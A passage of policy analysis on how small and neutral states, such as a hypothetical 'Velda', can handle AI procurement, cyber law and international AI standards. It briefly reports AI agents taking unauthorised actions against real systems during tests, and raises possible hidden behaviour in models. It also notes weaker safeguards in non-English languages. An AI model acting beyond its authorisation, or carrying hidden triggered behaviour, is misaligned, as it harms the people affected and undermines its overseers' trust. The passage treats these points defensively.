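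During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States read Argentina's messages and passed what it learned to Britain. Iran had long been suspicious, and in 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the scheme. It held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million that the BND had secretly provided.

### What the Swiss inquiry found

The Washington Post and two broadcasters revealed the ownership in February 2020. The GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, published its findings that November. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) concludes that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that the company belonged to foreign agencies and exported weak machines. The service collected technical details so it could read the machines' traffic itself, and later did so with American consent.

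The committee therefore held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities. Swiss law allowed the cooperation, but the committee found it wrong that no defence minister had learned of it until 2019. The head of the intelligence service received clear information in 2017 but refused to accept it in writing. According to the CIA's history, one minister knew in the 1990s, but he denies it.

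Switzerland's own Crypto AG machines were secure. The authorities had specialists who could check the machines and influence their design. The investigating committee added that the skill of testing a cipher is inseparable from the skill of breaking one. But another Swiss company sold insecure machines to the federal government, including the intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), citing Swiss television, identifies the company as Omnisec. The defence ministry fixed the weakness once it found out.

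**Did Switzerland break the law of neutrality?** The committee looked mainly at Swiss law. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, a professor of international law in Zurich, who saw a clear violation because Switzerland had acted as America's "sidekick". The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question mattered only if the authorities had known.

Rodriguez, a Swiss foreign ministry lawyer writing in a personal capacity, considers a violation of neutrality law unlikely but not impossible. That law applied when the United States fought Yugoslavia in the Kosovo War of 1999 and invaded Iraq in 2003. Both countries had rigged Crypto AG machines, and the Swiss intelligence service already knew this. If Crypto AG delivered or serviced machines for either country around that time, Switzerland broke its duties as a neutral state, but nobody has shown publicly that the company did.

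### What Crypto AG means for buying AI

A buyer that cannot inspect a product depends on its maker's honesty. The committee concluded that Switzerland needs cipher suppliers that are Swiss-owned and make their machines in the country. But Omnisec made its machines in Switzerland too, and the government was protected because its own specialists could find the weakness.

Inspecting an AI model is harder than inspecting a cipher machine. Nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by reading a model's weights. Apertus, the Swiss public model, at least gives buyers more to check. If a model is hosted abroad, Velda cannot even be sure that it gets the same version as other customers.

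There is no evidence that any AI company secretly gives foreign governments a weaker model, but Velda can check cheaply by agreeing with two or three other countries to run the same 100 test problems every month and compare the results. A country that scored far lower than the others would have reason to ask why. The test could still miss a hidden flaw that only certain requests trigger.

The case also shows that a supplier based in a neutral country may not be neutral. Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 and could not establish who owned it, so a foreign buyer searching the company register had little chance of finding out. A company that sells "neutral" AI from Zurich may run an American model on American chips in a building that an American company owns. Velda should ask who made the model and the chips and who owns the building, but it should still test the product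 because the answers may be false.

### Is neutrality worth keeping?

The best argument for neutrality is that it can keep a country out of other countries' quarrels. Albania made an enemy of Iran partly by taking in an Iranian opposition group with American backing, which a careful neutral state might have refused. A neutral state also has better reason to keep both American and Chinese suppliers, and more governments may trust it to host talks or mediate.

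These benefits depend on whether other countries believe a state is neutral. In June 2023 pro-Russian hackers flooded Swiss government websites with traffic in the week that Ukraine's president addressed the Swiss parliament by video. Criminals have even less reason to care about neutrality. Ireland's health service lost most of its computer systems to Conti's ransomware in 2021, and AI agents broke into Swiss critical infrastructure in November 2026.

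A neutral country can also lose outside help and customers. NATO decides case by case whether to assist a partner, and an American official choosing who gets a restricted model may put allies first. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, because Swiss rules required it to treat both sides equally. Germany then had the ammunition made at home. A neutral state that sells cloud services or security software could likewise lose customers who fear being cut off in wartime.

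AI alone gives a state little reason to adopt or abandon neutrality, because alliance membership has not secured access to models and neutrality has not kept attackers away. A neutral country can stay neutral if its neighbours already respect its neutrality and it pays for its own defences. Becoming neutral is unlikely to protect a country much if it would have to persuade a hostile neighbour to accept its neutrality.

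### Questions for a neutral government

Späth argues that countries other than the United States and China can choose only between forms of "managed dependency" in AI. Neutral countries are no exception, so a government should be able to answer these questions before it relies on its status:

1. How many of last year's serious cyberattacks came from a state at war? The law of neutrality has no bearing on the rest.
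2. Would the country's most likely enemy accept that it is neutral, given its sanctions, exports and military exercises?
3. Do foreign armies use data centres on its territory, and may the government look at the contracts?
4. If someone launched an attack from its servers tonight, who would notice, and who could order a stop within an hour?
5. Who has promised in writing to help, and does the promise cover a cyberattack in peacetime?
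6. If its main AI supplier's government went to war, could it refuse that government's requests and still defend its networks with its fallback?
7. Which of its "neutral" suppliers has it tested itself?
8. If neutrality failed, how long would it take to join an alliance, and who would protect the country while it waited?

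## Influencing standards without a frontier laboratory

The 1907 rules on neutral territory protect weak states, and a Swiss officer, Colonel Eugène Borel, presented the draft to the Hague conference. Small states still try to shape rules they could never enforce, and they have five main ways to do it.

| Way | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply expertise | Estonia helped to write a guide for governments on cyber law | Governments can ignore experts |
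| Write the first draft | Costa Rica and Spain drafted the 2025 UN resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI | Larger states can rewrite it |
| Host the talks | Switzerland will hold the 2027 AI summit | A host has to look impartial |
| Build a test | Singapore published its AI Verify software | Nobody has to use it |
| Gather votes | Austria led a 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4 | The vote bound no one, and Russia and India were among the four |

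### Influence or attendance

A state's influence on a standard can be measured by identifying the clause, test or practice that would be different without that state. This requires comparing early drafts with the final text, finding out who proposed each change, and asking whether somebody else would have proposed it anyway. It is a stricter measure than the number of meetings joined or countries that signed the result, which governments like to report.

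If Velda's minister speaks at an AI summit and signs a declaration with 80 other countries, that shows only that Velda attended. If the declaration includes a request that developers warn national response teams before retiring a defensive model, and that request appeared only in Velda's draft, then Velda has influenced the text. It has influenced practice once a developer starts sending the warnings.

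The test can be unfair to small states, because a diplomat from Velda may get a sentence adopted by persuading Germany to propose it. Velda should keep dated copies of its proposals, at least so that its parliament can judge whether the travel was worth the money.

### Estonia and the Tallinn Manual

Estonia proposed a cyber defence centre to NATO in 2004, the year it joined, according to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*. A NATO commander approved the idea in 2006, but the other allies became alarmed only after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. By then Estonia had a plan they could join, and it founded the centre with six of them in Tallinn in May 2008. The centre now has 39 member countries, which fund and staff it, and Estonia chairs the steering committee.

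In 2009 the centre began working out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The first Tallinn Manual, from 2013, dealt with attacks serious enough to count as a use of force or to form part of a war. The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), added the lesser incidents governments face daily and set out 154 rules with commentary. Nineteen legal experts wrote it under Michael Schmitt, an American professor, with the Estonian lawyer Liis Vihul as managing editor. Legal advisers from more than 35 states discussed the draft at a consultation, according to Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0*. The book represents only the experts' views, as CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* notes, so it binds no state, including Estonia.

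Only states can settle the law, but the experts gave governments numbered rules to accept or reject. Rule 4, for example, forbids states from violating each other's sovereignty by cyber means. Britain said in 2018 that it did not recognise such a rule. Canada wrote in 2022 that "territorial sovereignty is a rule under international law", according to CCDCOE's collection of national positions.

This dispute would matter if a foreign government's AI agents copied Velda's tax records without damaging anything. Most NATO allies would weigh the scale and severity of the intrusion to decide whether it violated Velda's sovereignty. On the British view, no rule prohibits violations of sovereignty as such, though the intrusion might be unlawful for another reason. If the intrusion was unlawful, Velda may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a victim may use to make the wrongdoer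 stop.

Velda has few countermeasures worth fearing, so it would want stronger friendly states to take them on its behalf. Most of the manual's experts thought this unlawful. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, announced that her country considered it lawful. France rejected the idea that year, while Costa Rica and Ireland have since accepted versions of it. The law remains unsettled, but Estonia's proposal, which would help small states most, changed what other governments argue about.

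*A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, a 2018 study of eleven cyber operations, found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn Manual's rules. Governments have since published much more about their legal positions. A 2026 analysis by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that 27 of the 32 NATO allies had stated a position, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. All 27 accept that existing international law applies, and none wants a new treaty. They still disagree about sovereignty, and several consider it unsettled whether data alone can be the target of an attack in the legal sense.

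The five allies that have not published a national position on how international law applies in cyberspace are Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey. Albania's absence from the list of publishers is surprising after Iran's 2022 cyberattack on it. Only 37 states worldwide have published a position, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). A state that has never written down what it considers illegal will have to work it out during an attack.

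Estonia's foreign ministry also worked with Japan's, CCDCOE in Tallinn and the University of Exeter on the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, to help governments that want to write a position. The project took a year and produced 176 pages, including a two-page checklist for busy officials. It had a grant of £75,000, according to the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*.

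Estonia passes the test, but it deserves less credit than people often give it. Without Estonia, NATO would probably still have founded a cyber centre somewhere after 2007, and American lawyers would still have written about the subject. Estonia can take credit for having a centre ready within about a year of the attacks and for arguing for collective countermeasures. It can't take credit for the manual's 154 rules, because independent experts chose them.

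A third edition has been in preparation since 2021. Until it appears, governments have to apply rules from 2017 to break-ins that AI agents carry out in a few hours. Most of those rules depend on an attack's effects rather than the technology used, so they still apply to attacks that cause damage, but they do not settle the dispute over what a state should have known about attacks from its territory.

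### Singapore's tests and guides

Singapore has mostly tried to influence AI through practical tools. RSIS lists three of the country's projects: the AI Verify tests, the Singapore Consensus on safety research and a playbook for small states.

Singapore's government released AI Verify in 2022 and made it open-source a year later. It is software with a checklist of 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight. Companies run it on their own AI systems. The software measures robustness, explainability and whether a system treats groups of people differently, while staff answer questions about the other principles. AI Verify has no pass mark. The first version could not test large language models, so Singapore added a separate tool, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

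Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the first members of the foundation that maintains AI Verify. Membership is weak evidence of adoption, since a large company can join a foundation without changing its practices. In October 2023 Singapore and the American standards agency NIST published a table matching AI Verify's checks to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A company that has done the Singaporean checks can reuse much of the work for an American customer. In 2025 Singapore also paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which was real use, though Singapore had organised it.

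The best evidence that other countries have adopted Singapore's approach is ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI governance. The ten countries of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, adopted it at a ministers' meeting in Singapore in February 2024. The guide does not carry Singapore's name, but its four main parts, from internal governance to communication with the public, follow a framework that Singapore first published in 2019. ASEAN had a real alternative, because EU officials had been encouraging Asian governments to adopt binding rules like the EU's. Without Singapore, the guide would probably have had a different structure and might have come later. However, it is written for ordinary business uses of AI and does little about models that can break into networks.

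In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from American and Chinese institutions. They agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The document imposes no duties, and most of its topics were already familiar because it drew on an existing international report on AI safety. It is hard to name a laboratory that changed its research because of it. Singapore's contribution was to bring Americans and Chinese together, which few other governments could have done that spring.

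Singapore and Rwanda launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* at the UN in September 2024. It collects AI policies from members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore founded in 1992. The forum has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership, so they could carry many General Assembly votes if they agreed. They rarely vote as a bloc because their interests differ, as those of Iceland and Rwanda do. A ministry with two officials can save weeks by copying a neighbour's policy from the playbook, but nobody can yet trace a law or procurement rule to it.

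### The network of testing institutes

Singapore's influence on how governments test AI models is easier to trace. The country belongs to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Schwab et al.). The ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Singapore is the only one with fewer than 10 million people. Small EU countries take part only through the Commission's AI Office. Kenya has a larger population but is in a small state's position when dealing with AI companies, and it joined before it had an AI safety institute.

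In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which network members tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English, a gap attackers could exploit by writing their requests in another language. American and British institutes had little reason to write thousands of test questions in languages that most of their citizens do not speak.

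Anyone could download both models. Joining the network does not entitle a country to see a model before release. Britain and the United States got early access through their own agreements with developers, and Britain's institute still missed Mythos 5.1. A small state should therefore join to learn methods and share the work, and negotiate for access separately.

Setting up a testing institute costs far more than the computing for a single test. Singapore's institute is part of a university centre that started in 2022 with S$50 million, about $36 million at the time. Britain began with £100 million. At AISI's early price of £65 for an attempt on its simulated company network, ten attempts each by five models would cost £3,250. Even if longer attempts by newer models cost ten times as much, the total would be £32,500, less than half a specialist's yearly pay.

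Most of the money goes on people who can design tests and notice when a result is wrong, and on keeping the tests contained. Schwab and colleagues mention that AISI recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten test runs. A small institute that accidentally connected its test network to the internet could cause the kind of attack it was set up to prevent.

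Velda could afford to build one good test, such as a realistic copy of a town water utility. Two engineers could build it in a year for about $240,000 in salaries. They could publish most of it and keep some parts secret so that developers could not train on them. Velda would then offer the test to Singapore and Britain. If no other institute had used it after two years, Velda should return the engineers to its response team, which needs them.

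Testing changes little when the tester has no authority. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its results. Velda's finance ministry could make up for this by refusing to buy any model for the grid until the institute has tested it. A developer may not care about losing one Veldan contract, but it would care more if several countries used the same test in their tenders.

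### Switzerland and the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. In spring 2022 it began negotiating what GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the first binding international treaty on AI. Thomas Schneider, a senior Swiss official, chaired the talks. Eleven non-member countries took part, including the United States, Japan, Costa Rica and Uruguay, according to EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). None of the eleven came from Africa or South-East Asia, so even Singapore was absent.

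The negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, written shortly before the talks ended, reports that the EU and campaigners wanted it to cover companies unless a government temporarily exempted them. The United States strongly favoured a treaty that covered only public bodies, under which governments would merely "seek to ensure" that companies behaved. The Swiss delegation supported the American option.

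The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, is a compromise. Article 3 sets out whom it covers.

| Activity | What a member of the treaty must do |
|---|---|
| AI used by public bodies, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| AI used by other companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles or by other suitable measures |
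| Protecting national security | Nothing under this treaty, though other international law still applies |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy |
| National defence | Nothing |

Governments have to declare how they will deal with companies. Norway promised to apply the full principles to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged governments to apply the full principles to them, as Norway later promised to do. PACE based its opinion on a report by an Icelandic member, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir. Norway was due to adopt the EU's AI rules anyway, so the opinion may have made no difference.

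The convention's exemptions exclude most of what concerns a cyber defender. An American order like the one of June 2026 would count as national security, and a dangerous model still inside a laboratory would usually count as research. The convention is more useful to a citizen wrongly refused a benefit by a public agency's AI.

Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI treaty in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. No EU country has signed separately. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a member, so its ratification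 counts towards the five but not the three.

Fourteen of the 21 signatories have fewer than 10 million people, and they could bring the treaty into force without waiting for any larger signatory to ratify. Ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have fewer than 600,000 people, would be enough. If all four ratified by the end of December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

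Switzerland, which chaired the treaty talks, will not be among the first to ratify. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty, but OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) schedules public consultation on the necessary law for spring 2027, and parliament must vote after that. Switzerland will probably still be outside the treaty when it hosts the AI summit in June 2027.

The clause on companies in the Council of Europe's treaty would probably look much the same if Norway or the Netherlands had chaired the talks instead of Switzerland. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* attributes the clause's flexibility to the United States and its allies, and suggests that the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. Britain, Canada and Japan shared the American view.

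Schneider may have influenced who signed. He argued that a treaty written only for Europe would leave it "a closed club", and the signatories include Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Critics told reporters that he and the organisation's staff had favoured American arguments. He replied that every side accused him of neglecting its position, and that as chair he could not give his own opinion. Ireland faced the same limit when it chaired the Council of the EU.

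### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the fifth in the series of international AI summits on 21 and 22 June 2027. OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, as the government's delegate. The Swiss government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, which is roughly 70 times the grant for Estonia's handbook.

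The host of an AI summit can hope to get companies to make promises that outsiders can check. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. The Paris summit in 2025 was also well attended, but it produced no such list of promises, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement.

Switzerland should decide now which achievement it wants to point to in July 2027. A general statement about trust would look much the same whichever country hosted. A promise by the main developers to notify registered national response teams before withdrawing a defensive model would be a Swiss achievement, if Switzerland drafted it and persuaded the companies beforehand. Other small states can help, because governments may hold their own preparatory events on the "Road to Geneva". Velda could use one to present its proposed sentence,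 preferably with two neighbours and a developer already in favour.

### When the powerful ignore the rules

None of this can force an unwilling company or producer state to comply. Russian hackers, for example, continued after nineteen lawyers published a manual. Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control of its own AI development as a strategic necessity. The record supports him so far. China has not signed the Council of Europe's treaty, and the United States signed it after getting flexibility on private companies but has not ratified it, which would require two-thirds of the Senate.

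Small states could refuse to weaken a treaty for a country that may never join. They did this in Oslo in 1997, at the final talks on banning anti-personnel landmines. Austria had written the first draft, and Norway hosted the talks. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, the others refused, and the United States never joined. The treaty took effect in March 1999, only 15 months after it opened for signature. Even outside the treaty, the United States hardly used these mines for about two decades.

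The landmine treaty also shows how such a rule can weaken. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Mines were easier to give up than AI would be, since most armies had other weapons and no large industry depended on selling mines.

Some voluntary AI practices later become law. Schwab and colleagues cite an expectation that shared tests and market demands will gradually come to work like regulation. This has already happened with published safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had them before the Seoul summit, where other companies promised to publish their own, and California's SB 53 made publication compulsory for the largest developers from January 2026. If a small state improves such a practice while it is still voluntary, another country may adopt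 the small state's wording in law a few years later.

Some rules also work without the participation of frontier AI producers. Small states can agree among themselves on a log format, a test for models that run water systems, or a list of cyber operations they all consider illegal. Agreeing that an attack broke the law is often the slowest part of imposing sanctions, and the Tallinn rules could help a group of governments do it within days. A government with only a few specialists should assign them to repairs and fallback arrangements first, and lend one to a drafting group when it has specific wording to propose.
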